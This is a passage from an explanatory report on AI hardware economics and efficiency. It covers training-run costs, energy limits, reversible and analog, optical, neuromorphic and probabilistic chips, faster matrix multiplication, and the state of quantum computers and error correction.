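Lower precision and better manufacturing have helped to improve efficiency steadily. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the computation leading chips do per joule had doubled about every two years. In its November 2026 overview, Epoch AI repeats the figure of 40% a year but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29% a year. In the overview's own example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year.

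Performance per dollar has doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or risen about 32% a year. The recent rise has been faster. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year, after inflation. That period is short, and the gains were uneven. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300.

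The figures since 2023 measure performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the bits in each number. Doubling a chip's speed by halving the length of the numbers therefore leaves its measured performance unchanged. By this measure, Epoch AI found that a GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. Some custom chips deliver even more per dollar, partly because Nvidia charges a high margin.

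### Why total power use still rises

The computing capacity of new AI chips is growing faster than their energy efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, the power those new chips need still grows about 1.8-fold. Efficiency and performance per dollar have improved at similar rates over the long run, so each dollar spent on chips has continued to add about the same number of watts, and total power follows total spending. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State.

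Cheaper computation may encourage more use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a Jevons paradox, after the economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption. *Photons = Tokens* argues that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold. The growth in spending is consistent with that claim, but models also became able to do many more tasks over the same years, so falling prices are only one possible cause.

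Users have also moved to models that do more work per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of running standard tests over time. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18, because they were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. Hardware explains little of the fall. For models whose weights anyone can download, the same research group attributes about 1.3× a year to cheaper hardware and about 3× to better algorithms, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Competition between sellers probably accounts for much of the rest.

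### The bill for a run of 10^26 operations

The table uses these figures to estimate the cost of a training run of 10^26 FLOP, about 16 times as many as in the 70-billion-parameter example. It compares the H100 with the B300, a 2025 chip that Epoch AI counts as about 2.5 H100s. Both columns assume 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and chips that draw their full rated power throughout.

Data centres also need power for CPUs, networks, cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI found that GPUs account for about 40% of the power in AI data centres, so the total is about 2.5 times the chips' own use. The table assumes an electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and a chip life of four years, which is close to the 3.9 years that Epoch AI found between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

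| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 700 W | 1,400 W |
| Price per chip | $25,000 | $43,000 |
| Chip-hours needed | 70 million | 28 million |
| Electricity, with overhead | 123 GWh | 97 GWh |
| Electricity bill | $10 million | $8 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 100 days | 29,000 | 11,600 |
| Purchase price of those chips | $730 million | $500 million |
| Share of that price used up by the run | $50 million | $34 million |

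The largest uncertainty is how much of the chips' price to count towards this run. Buying them for this run alone would cost a company at least half a billion dollars, but it could use them for other work for most of their lives. The electricity costs about a fifth as much as the wear on the chips, so doubling its price would raise the combined cost by less than a fifth. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could nearly halve the chip-hours and every figure below them, if utilisation stayed the same.

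The table leaves out servers, network equipment, buildings and staff. A rental price covers all of these except the developer's own staff, and also includes the owner's profit. At an assumed $2 an hour for each H100, the run would cost $140 million. The cost of a fixed amount of computation keeps falling. If performance per dollar continued to improve by 49% a year, the chips for the same run would cost about one-seventh as much after five years.

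### One run and a developer's total spending

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A rented run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 1.4% of what Anthropic spent that quarter. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

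The rest pays for answering users' requests, for experiments and for training runs that never lead to a product. Axios notes that some of it reserves future capacity through data-centre leases and power contracts. Public accounts rarely separate these uses. Epoch AI could divide spending into research compute, other compute, staff and remaining costs for only three companies: the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai and, in part, Anthropic.

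Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs is nevertheless growing 3.5-fold a year. This fits the other trends, since training compute grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute as the year before. A rival that already knew how to train a particular model might pay for little more than the final run, while the original developer also had to pay for the experiments that led to it.

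### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for some steps of a computation. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so a memory cell that could have been in either of two states can afterwards be in only one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings together to shrink, so the surroundings must gain possible states, which they do by absorbing heat. Bérut and colleagues tested this prediction in 2012 with a microscopic glass bead that a laser could hold in either of two positions. As they erased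 the bead's position more slowly, the heat released fell towards Landauer's value.

An H100 at its peak uses about 250 million times this minimum for every FLOP, but the comparison exaggerates the room for improvement because a single FLOP erases many bits. A circuit that multiplies two numbers contains thousands of logic gates, and most of them lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The other three possible input pairs all produce 0, so the inputs cannot be recovered from an output of 0. Each gate also overwrites its previous result whenever that result changes.

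Ordinary chips face other limits before they reach Landauer's. Their voltages must be well above random thermal noise to keep errors rare. They also use energy to charge the wires between gates, and some current leaks through transistors that are switched off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the combined effect of these limits on CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all digital chips. Its central estimate is a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 operations on 4-bit numbers per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would take about 16 years to reach that maximum. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about wiring. Even at the estimated maximum, each operation would use about 70,000 times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit.

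### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer could avoid such steps. It would save every intermediate result, copy out the final answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns the memory holding the intermediate results to its starting state without erasing anything. The gates have to be reversible too. One example is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits in and gives three out, and flips the third bit only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two. Because those two are unchanged, a second pass through the gate undoes the step.

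Reversible circuits also have to handle charge differently. An ordinary chip connects a wire to the power supply to write a 1 and to ground to write a 0, and all the energy stored on the wire becomes heat. A reversible circuit changes the voltage gradually and returns most of the charge to the supply. If each change takes twice as long, the circuit loses about half as much energy to resistance.

However, slower circuits do less work. In the H100 example, running the chips at half speed would use up another $50 million of their value and save less than the $10 million electricity bill. Reversible chips would also need extra circuits and memory for intermediate results. They would make economic sense only if they were much cheaper to build, or if power and cooling were so scarce that operators couldn't run additional ordinary chips.

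Reversible computing is at an early stage. University groups have built small reversible circuits since the 1990s, and the start-up Vaire Computing is trying to turn them into a product. In early 2025, IEEE Spectrum reported that Vaire's first test chip would recover energy from a single arithmetic circuit. The company planned a processor for AI inference in 2027 and thought a 4,000-fold gain in efficiency might be 10 or 15 years away.

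### Whether better mathematics cuts the bill

The number of operations could fall instead. The ordinary way to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n^3 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to use fewer. Split each matrix into four blocks, a, b, c and d in the first and e, f, g and h in the second. The top right block of the answer is af + bh. Strassen's method obtains it as

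a(f − h) + (a + b)h = af − ah + ah + bh.

The two ah terms cancel. This saves nothing by itself, but the method reuses both products elsewhere in the answer, so it needs seven block multiplications instead of eight. Multiplying the blocks the same way, and then the blocks within them, reduces the number of multiplications to about n^2.81.

The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n, and the exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach. By early 2026 researchers had shown that it is at most about 2.37, and many expected it to be 2. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the proof also sets a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every matrix size,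 not counting additions.

For matrices with n = 8,192 rows, n^3 is 550 billion and n^(9/4) is 640 million, about 860 times smaller. But the exponent describes only how the work grows with n, not the constant that multiplies it. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit method that approaches an exponent of 9/4. It combines c multiplications of polynomials to yield c + 2 results, the last of them only in part. The method can approach an exponent of 2.37 with c = 10 and about 2.26 with c = 100, but only by repeating the construction over many variables and rounds. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. Maier likewise concludes that the theorem would not change practical computing.

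Even without those constants, the speed of reading and writing memory would soon limit the gain. At this size, an H100 needs about 1.1 milliseconds for the arithmetic in the ordinary method, and 0.12 milliseconds to read the two matrices and write the answer. Removing almost all the arithmetic would therefore make the multiplication only about nine times faster.

Strassen's older method helps a little at the sizes AI uses. In *FalconGEMM*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested software that chooses among methods of this kind and uses the ordinary one where they wouldn't help. On multiplications taken from language models, it was 8% to 18% faster than standard libraries. The methods' extra additions create intermediate matrices, and moving these to and from memory can cancel the saving in arithmetic. The methods also offer little when a model generates text for a few users, because memory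 already limits the speed.

Rounding causes a separate problem. Some of Strassen's sums combine rows from different tokens, and at 8-bit floating-point precision the unwanted terms may not cancel completely. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put two unrelated requests through a model in the same batch and changed only the text of the second. The model's answer to the first request changed in 40% to 44% of cases with FalconGEMM, but never with an ordinary 8-bit method.

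Xie and colleagues solved this by doing the sums on integers, which cancel exactly. Their version applies Strassen's method twice and needs 49 block multiplications instead of 64, a saving of 23%. In a complete serving system, it raised output by only 1.2% to 5.6% on four models. They ran it on Nvidia's H20, a chip whose arithmetic is slow relative to its memory bandwidth, so the gain on an H100 would probably be smaller.

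## Analog, optical, brain-inspired and probabilistic chips

On an ordinary AI chip, reading a weight from main memory takes far more energy than multiplying by it. Several groups of engineers are trying to avoid this energy use by changing how a machine stores and combines numbers. Their designs fall into four families, all classical, meaning they don't use qubits.

| Family | What does the calculation | Is it digital? |
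|---|---|---|
| Analog in-memory | Currents flow through memory cells that hold the weights, and add up on shared wires | No, though its inputs and outputs usually are |
| Optical | Light passes through elements that dim it according to the weights, and detectors add it up | No, and electronics usually do the steps between layers |
| Neuromorphic, or brain-inspired | Many small cores sit beside their own memory and, in the strict sense, send signals only when something happens | Often yes |
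| Probabilistic, or thermodynamic | Circuits flip at random between two states, with odds that depend on their neighbours | Partly: the states are bits, but physical noise sets them |

### A matrix product in a grid of memory cells

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which measures how easily current flows through it. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals the voltage across it times its conductance, so the cell multiplies the voltage by the weight. When several cells share an output wire, their currents add up.

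An analog chip could compute the small layer from the first section, with inputs 2 and 5. In this example, 0.1 volts represents an input of 1, and a conductance of 10 microsiemens represents a weight of 1.

1. Converters turn the digital inputs into 0.2 and 0.5 volts on two input wires.
2. The first output wire has cells of 10 and 30 microsiemens, which pass 2 and 15 microamps. The wire carries 17 microamps, and the output is 17.
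3. The second wire has cells of 40 and 0 microsiemens and carries 8 microamps.
4. The third output has a weight of −2, but a conductance cannot be negative. The chip uses two wires, one for positive weights and one for negative. They carry 5 and 4 microamps, and a circuit subtracts to get 1.
5. Converters measure the results and turn them back into digital numbers.

An in-memory compute chip does all the multiplications in a grid of cells at once, without moving the weights. *Deep neural network inference with a 64-core in-memory compute chip* describes an IBM chip in which each core has a grid of 256 by 256 cells, so a core can do 65,536 multiplications in one step.

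### What noise does to precision

No cell holds exactly the conductance it should. If every cell in the example is up to 5% off, the first output can be wrong by at most 5%. The third output is the difference between two larger currents, 5 − 4 = 1, so it can come out as 5.25 − 3.8 = 1.45, an error of 45%.

Averaging repeated readings reduces errors that change from one reading to the next, but not errors that date from when the chip was programmed, which stay the same in every calculation. Halving the changing errors takes four readings, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as much time and energy. Going from 4 bits to 8 this way would take 256 times as much, compared with about four times as much in a digital multiplier. The shift in AI towards 4-bit numbers therefore suits analog designs, although it also makes digital chips cheaper to run.

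### The cost of conversion

The small layer needs five conversions for six multiplications, so the conversions would probably outweigh the savings. A grid of 256 by 256 cells needs only 512 conversions for 65,536 multiplications, but larger grids produce results that are harder to measure. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers can give a 16-bit result, and adding 256 such results can take 24 bits. An 8-bit converter keeps only the top third of those bits, while a more precise one takes more power and space. According to *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, this is why conversion often undermines the advantage of computing in memory.

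Digital circuits usually handle the remaining steps, such as the functions between layers. If those steps and the conversions between analog and digital signals used a tenth of the energy of an all-digital system, total energy use could fall at most tenfold, even if the analog core used no energy.

Efficiency figures depend on which parts of a system they cover. The review *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* reports that IBM's 64-core chip does 9.76 trillion operations per joule. An H100 does about 2.8 trillion at its 8-bit peak, but its figure includes the power used by 80 gigabytes of memory, while the IBM chip holds only about 4 million weights. Another IBM chip, described in *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, had none of the digital cores or working memory that a finished product would need.

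### Language models on analog memory

Small language models already run well on analog chips. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (Mackin, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) describes a single chip holding 7.1 million weights, with about four memory cells for each. On seven standard language tasks, average accuracy was 1.8% below that of an ordinary digital version. Fine-tuning the model to account for the hardware's errors had improved accuracy by 4.4%. The memory cells' conductances also drifted, which lowered accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, but recalibration kept the loss below 1%.

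Noise did more damage to a model a thousand times larger. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the matrix multiplications of language models with 8 billion parameters on 16 analog chips and did everything else digitally. The typical error in a weight was about 15%. Llama 3's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. Feng and colleagues estimate that the error would have to be about 3% to keep the loss within 2%.

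They also tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with blanks, fills in the words it is most confident about and leaves the others until it has more context, rather than writing from left to right. LLaDA's score fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%, and it could tolerate errors of about 9%. A diffusion model can put off a doubtful choice, whereas a wrong word in an ordinary model immediately becomes context for every later word. In a 45-million-parameter model, forcing a choice eight rounds later cut the mismatch in the rest of the text from 0.835 to 0.265, but extra rounds take time and energy.

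### Computing with light

In an optical processor, the brightness of a beam can represent an input. A component dims the beam to apply the weight, and a detector adds up the light that reaches it. Using light avoids the energy that an electronic chip uses to charge its wires. But beams of light hardly affect one another, so electronics usually carry out the steps between layers.

Lightmatter described one of the most complete optical processors in *Nature* in 2025. It has four optical cores, each handling a 128-by-128 grid (Dumé 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that the processor ran three kinds of existing neural network without retraining: an image recogniser (ResNet), a language model (BERT) and a program that plays Atari games. Their accuracy was close to that of 32-bit digital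 arithmetic.

Two techniques made this possible. The numbers in a block share one scale factor, chosen to fit the largest, so blocks of small numbers and blocks of large ones both use the available range. The processor also amplifies each analog result before converting it to digital, which lets the converter register small differences but risks cutting off the largest values.

Lightmatter describes its optical processor's efficiency as comparable to that of electronic systems. The processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 1.2 picojoules per operation. The H100 uses 0.7 picojoules per operation at its peak and is 15 times faster. The comparison is rough because the number formats differ, but it shows no energy saving from light so far.

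Microsoft's analog optical computer avoids most conversions between analog and digital. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes the machine. It is built as a loop, with light doing the matrix multiplication and analog electronics doing the rest. A signal goes round the loop in about 20 nanoseconds and circulates until the numbers stop changing. The machine converts the result to digital form only after that. The loop also resists noise, because each pass pulls a disturbed signal back towards the same final state.

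The machine holds 256 weights, or 4,096 if it processes them in 16 successive groups. With 4,096 weights, it correctly classified about 98% of handwritten digits in the MNIST test and 89% of clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. This was slightly better than a simple digital network with the same number of parameters. However, an ordinary computer first compressed each picture from 784 numbers to 16. In the 256-weight version, that digital step used 12,544 weights. Noise was a bigger problem when the output had to be a precise number, and the team averaged up to 11 runs to get smooth curves.

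Kalinin and colleagues project that a larger version could do 500 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, compared with 4.5 trillion for a GPU. The projection assumes 25 optical modules holding 100 million weights, about 390,000 times as many as the present machine holds at once. Digital chips may also be able to reach that efficiency, since the limit that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for ordinary transistor technology is about nine times the projected figure, though for 4-bit operations.

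### Brain-inspired chips

Neurons in the brain are mostly quiet and send short pulses, called spikes, when their input passes a threshold. Chips that are neuromorphic in the strict sense copy this pattern and compute only when a signal arrives. If input 1 of the small layer were zero, such a chip would skip all three multiplications that use that input. Standard language models produce few zeros, so researchers usually have to redesign a model before it benefits from these chips.

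Intel's Loihi 2 is event-driven in this way but fully digital. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Abreu and colleagues adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to the chip. In preliminary results, it had up to three times the throughput of transformers on a small GPU and used half the energy.

IBM's NorthPole is also digital, but it borrows the brain's pairing of memory with computation rather than its spikes. Each of its 256 cores has its own memory, so weights never leave the chip during inference. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, connected 288 NorthPole cards in a rack that uses 30 kilowatts. The rack runs three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model with 28 users each, and each user gets a token every 2.8 milliseconds.

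That is about 30,000 tokens a second, or one joule per token for the whole rack, which is within the range the previous section gives for existing systems. The speed is impressive for a 12-nanometre chip, but an H100 could in principle read the whole model in 1.2 milliseconds at 4 bits per weight. Each NorthPole chip holds only 224 megabytes, so one copy of the model takes up 84 cards.

### Chips that use noise

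Some AI programs need random numbers. An image generator, for example, starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in steps. Digital chips use energy to suppress physical noise and then more energy to calculate random-looking numbers. *Thermodynamic AI and the fluctuation frontier* (Coles, Szczepanski and colleagues, 2023) proposes hardware that uses the physical noise directly.

The basic part in designs by the start-up Extropic is a probabilistic bit, or p-bit, a circuit that fluctuates between +1 and −1. Its neighbours influence the odds:

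chance of +1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−2s)).

Here s is the sum of the neighbours' states, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, plus an adjustable bias. If a p-bit has no bias and one neighbour, connected with strength 0.5, its chance of being +1 is 73% when the neighbour is +1 and 27% when the neighbour is −1. After many rounds of updates, a grid of p-bits tends to show the patterns its connections make most likely. Training adjusts the connections until those patterns resemble the training pictures.

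Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, estimate that a chip of this kind could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. The images were black-and-white versions of the Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, and Extropic's team generated them by simulating the chip on a GPU. The team estimated the chip's energy use from measurements of a real random-bit circuit and a physical model of the other parts. An eight-step model with a grid of 70 by 70 p-bits and 250 rounds per step makes 9.8 million updates per image. Each update uses an estimated 2 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule), so an image takes about 20 nanojoules.

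Jelinčič and colleagues estimated the GPU's energy use by dividing the number of operations by the manufacturer's efficiency rating, which understates the real figure. But a digital chip designed for the same kind of sampling might be a stronger competitor than a GPU. The estimated advantage also shrank on a richer task, generating small colour photographs. For this, they added a conventional neural network to translate between pictures and p-bits. The combination matched a purely conventional generator whose network was ten times as large, so the estimated energy saving fell to about tenfold.

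Extropic has since designed a larger chip, Z1. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) lists its specifications as 269,568 p-bits, more than 50 million samples a second and a power draw below one watt. If every p-bit updates at that rate, each update could use up to 74 femtojoules, so these figures don't confirm the paper's estimate of 2 femtojoules. The company had sent the design for manufacture by summer 2026 and plans to offer early access in 2027.

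Normal Computing, the start-up behind that proposal, has a working chip for generating images and video, CN101, which passed its first test in August 2025. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from ARIA, the British research agency that funds the project, calls the result "only an early signal" and gives a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency as a target. It is still unclear whether the useful signal will survive as such systems grow.

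### Training and frontier models

Nearly all these experiments are about inference. Training is harder on analog hardware because noise also affects the backward pass and the changes to each weight are tiny. If a memory cell has 100 distinct levels covering weights from −1 to 1, it can change only in steps of about 0.02, so an adjustment of 0.0001 would be lost.

The method in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) accumulates small adjustments until they are large enough to write into a cell. It adapts a finished model rather than training one from scratch, keeping the model's weights fixed and training only small additional matrices. It improved results on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters when the multiplication was noisy. Optical hardware has learned much simpler tasks. The device in *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium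 niobate* learned to classify pictures of 112 by 112 pixels. At its speed of 120 billion operations a second, the 70-billion-parameter training run from the first section would take 1.7 million years.

Nobody has publicly shown an analog, optical, spiking or probabilistic chip training a frontier model or serving one to users. The designs that Peake lists as having reached real deployment are all digital: GPUs, grid-based chips such as Google's TPU, and the processors of Cerebras and Groq.

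### Whether only engineering remains

Supporters argue that physics isn't what holds these designs back. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) calculates a theoretical energy saving of about 10 million times and concludes that "the remaining work is engineering." Jelinčič and colleagues appeal to Hooker's hardware lottery and think other hardware might have led researchers to more efficient methods than today's language models. LLaDA's tolerance of noise is some evidence that changing the model can help.

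The individual parts of optical computers appear practical to manufacture. Dumé notes that the optical companies Lightmatter and Lightelligence made their chips with standard processes, and Kalinin and colleagues point out that factories already produce every component of their machine in volume. Putting the parts together is harder. Lightmatter has to stabilise about a million optical elements individually against changes in temperature, and Microsoft's team still has to shrink its optics into modules about 4 centimetres across.

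Software is improving too. Lightmatter's processor runs programs written in PyTorch, a standard AI framework, and Extropic has released tools for programming its chips. But software can't remove the trade-off between noise, precision and energy, or add wires that a chip lacks. Jelinčič and colleagues found that adding p-bits could make results worse unless each one also had more connections, and they doubt that the layouts easiest to wire will suit complex data.

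*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes giving up programmability and building an analog machine that can run only one model. That could save a lot of energy, but the owner would need new hardware for each new model, and developers now replace their best models within months.

Lightmatter has put its optical processor aside for now and is concentrating on optical links between chips, where light moves data and doesn't have to do precise arithmetic.

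## How a quantum computer works and when it is faster

The analog and optical machines described above aim to make each multiplication more efficient, but a quantum computer does not. Each of its operations is far slower than a digital chip's, and *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a workshop held under the US National Quantum Initiative, considers that unlikely to change. A quantum computer can therefore be faster only on problems where it needs far fewer operations than a digital chip.

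### One qubit and one question

A qubit is a physical object with two distinguishable states, 0 and 1, such as two energy levels of an ion. Two numbers called amplitudes describe it, one for each state. A qubit is in a superposition when both amplitudes are non-zero. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the square of its amplitude. The measurement also destroys the superposition, so a second measurement repeats the first result.

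Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so two contributions to the same result can cancel, which is called interference. A common operation called the Hadamard gate changes amplitudes (a, b) to ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). It takes a qubit from 0, or (1, 0), to about (0.71, 0.71), which gives 0 or 1 with equal probability when measured. If a second Hadamard gate is applied before measurement, the contributions to 1 cancel and the qubit returns to exactly (1, 0), whereas a second coin toss is as random as the first.

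A small problem studied by the physicist David Deutsch in 1985 shows how this can save work. A function f takes 0 or 1 as input and returns 0 or 1, and the task is to find out whether f(0) equals f(1). An ordinary computer has to evaluate f twice. A quantum computer needs one evaluation:

1. A Hadamard gate takes the qubit from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71).
2. A circuit that evaluates f flips the sign of each amplitude for which f returns 1. If f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, the qubit is now at (0.71, −0.71).
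3. A second Hadamard gate takes it to (0, 1), so a measurement always gives 1. If f(0) and f(1) had been equal, the two amplitudes would have had the same sign, and the measurement would always have given 0.

In step 2 the circuit acts on both inputs together, but measuring the qubit at that point would give 0 or 1 at random and reveal nothing about f. Even the full procedure shows only whether the two values match, not what they are. Larger machines have the same limitation. A group of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, but Huang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vast World of Quantum Advantage* that measuring the qubits yields only about n bits of information. The common description of a quantum computer as trying every answer at once is therefore misleading. A quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before the measurement, and for most problems nobody knows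 an efficient way to do that.

### Quadratic and exponential speed-ups

Lov Grover found a general method for searching in 1996. Suppose that one of four boxes holds a prize. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each box, and all start at 0.5. One check flips the sign of the prize's amplitude, which gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The next operation reflects every amplitude about their average, 0.25. The three at 0.5 fall to 0 and the one at −0.5 rises to 1, so a measurement finds the prize after a single check, while opening boxes one at a time could take three.

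With more boxes, each round moves the amplitudes by less. Searching N possibilities takes about 0.79 × √N rounds, or 785,000 for a trillion possibilities, compared with an average of 500 billion ordinary checks. This is a quadratic speed-up: the number of steps falls to roughly its square root. In the 1990s Charles Bennett and others proved that no quantum algorithm that can only check candidates can do fundamentally better. A quantum computer therefore cannot try every answer at once, which would take only one check.

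Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring whole numbers has a much larger advantage. It works by finding how often a pattern of remainders repeats. For example, dividing 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on by 15 leaves remainders 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, which repeat every four steps. So 15 divides 2^4 − 1, which equals (2^2 − 1) × (2^2 + 1), or 3 × 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long to write out, but a quantum computer can find its length because interference cancels results that don't fit the repetition.

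The work Shor's algorithm does to factor a number grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits. For the best known classical methods, the work grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits, though a little more slowly than an exponential. Researchers usually call this difference an exponential speed-up, but it is an advantage only over known methods. According to Communications of the ACM, many experts believe that no classical algorithm can solve such problems efficiently, but nobody has proved it.

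### Building a reliable qubit

Qubits make mistakes far more often than transistors do. On Helios, Quantinuum's machine with 98 trapped ions as qubits, a two-qubit operation fails about once in 1,200 attempts. But calculating one energy level of FeMoco, a cluster of atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen into ammonia, would take about a billion three-qubit operations.

Quantum error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit over many physical ones. A simplified code stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. Measuring the three qubits directly would destroy a superposition, so the computer uses helper qubits to test whether the first and second agree, and whether the second and third agree, without revealing any of the values. If only the first pair disagrees, the first qubit has probably flipped. Real codes must also detect unwanted changes of sign. The machine repeats the tests continually,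 and an ordinary computer works out which errors would explain the results.

Extra qubits help only if they are good enough, since each one can also fail. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the usual rule:

logical error rate ∝ (p / threshold)^((d + 1)/2).

Here p is the physical error rate, and d is the code's distance, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the logical qubit without any test noticing. Below the threshold, a larger code makes the logical qubit more reliable, and above it a larger code makes things worse. Lavasani and colleagues, who work at Quantinuum, measured three sizes of code on Helios:

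| Distance | Physical qubits | Logical errors per round of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 5.5 × 10^-4 |
| 5 | 37 | 3.8 × 10^-5 |
| 7 | 73 | 5 × 10^-6 |

Each step up cut errors about 12-fold. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports the last figure as a record low, though it comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs. If errors kept falling at that rate, six more steps would bring them to about two in a trillion, using 541 physical qubits for each logical one. The surface code, a common alternative, would also need hundreds, according to *Breakeven demonstration of quantum low-density parity-check codes* (2026), which tests denser codes meant to need fewer.

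The record is for storing a qubit, which is easier than computing with it. Lavasani and colleagues also ran logical operations at distances 3 and 5, but only from a restricted set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. A useful algorithm needs at least one kind of operation outside that set, such as the T gate. In most designs, each T gate uses up a prepared group of qubits called a magic state, which the machine must check before using.

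This is a large part of why logical operations are slow. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) expect a single rotation of a logical qubit by an arbitrary angle to take dozens of T gates or similar operations, each made up of tens or hundreds of physical operations. The machine must also repeat its error tests throughout, and sometimes wait for the ordinary computer to interpret the results.

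### The machines of late 2026

Proctor and colleagues ran the same benchmark on machines from three developers. It measures how many basic operations are in the largest random circuit that a machine can run with acceptable accuracy, and how many operations the machine completes per second after allowing for errors.

| Machine | Type of qubit | Largest circuit | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
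| Google Willow | Superconducting circuits | 216 | 20,000,000 |
| IBM ibm_boston | Superconducting circuits | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum Helios | Trapped ions | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with logical qubits | Trapped ions, simple code | 40 | 4.9 |

Helios was slower and less capable when it used logical qubits, partly because the team chose a code for its simplicity. Even the best result is about 100,000 times smaller than the 340 million operations that Proctor and colleagues estimate for FeMoco. If physical qubits kept improving at their recent rate, machines would be able to run that many operations between 2050 and 2070. Some developers plan to reach that point in the early 2030s, which would require progress about four times as fast. Good logical qubits could make that possible, because adding physical qubits to them reduces errors.

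Developers also announce much larger numbers of logical qubits than the four in that test, but the numbers aren't comparable. In *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even*, Dasu, DeCross and colleagues (2026) fitted 48 error-corrected logical qubits onto Helios. Their code could not repair every error it found, so they discarded 38% of runs in each round of correction. At that rate, fewer than 1% of runs would survive ten rounds. They also made 94 logical qubits with a code that detects errors but cannot repair them. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that the 30 logical qubits the company Infleqtion made from 80 atoms also use detection without repair. Discarding faulty runs works only for short calculations, because nearly every run of a long one contains an error.

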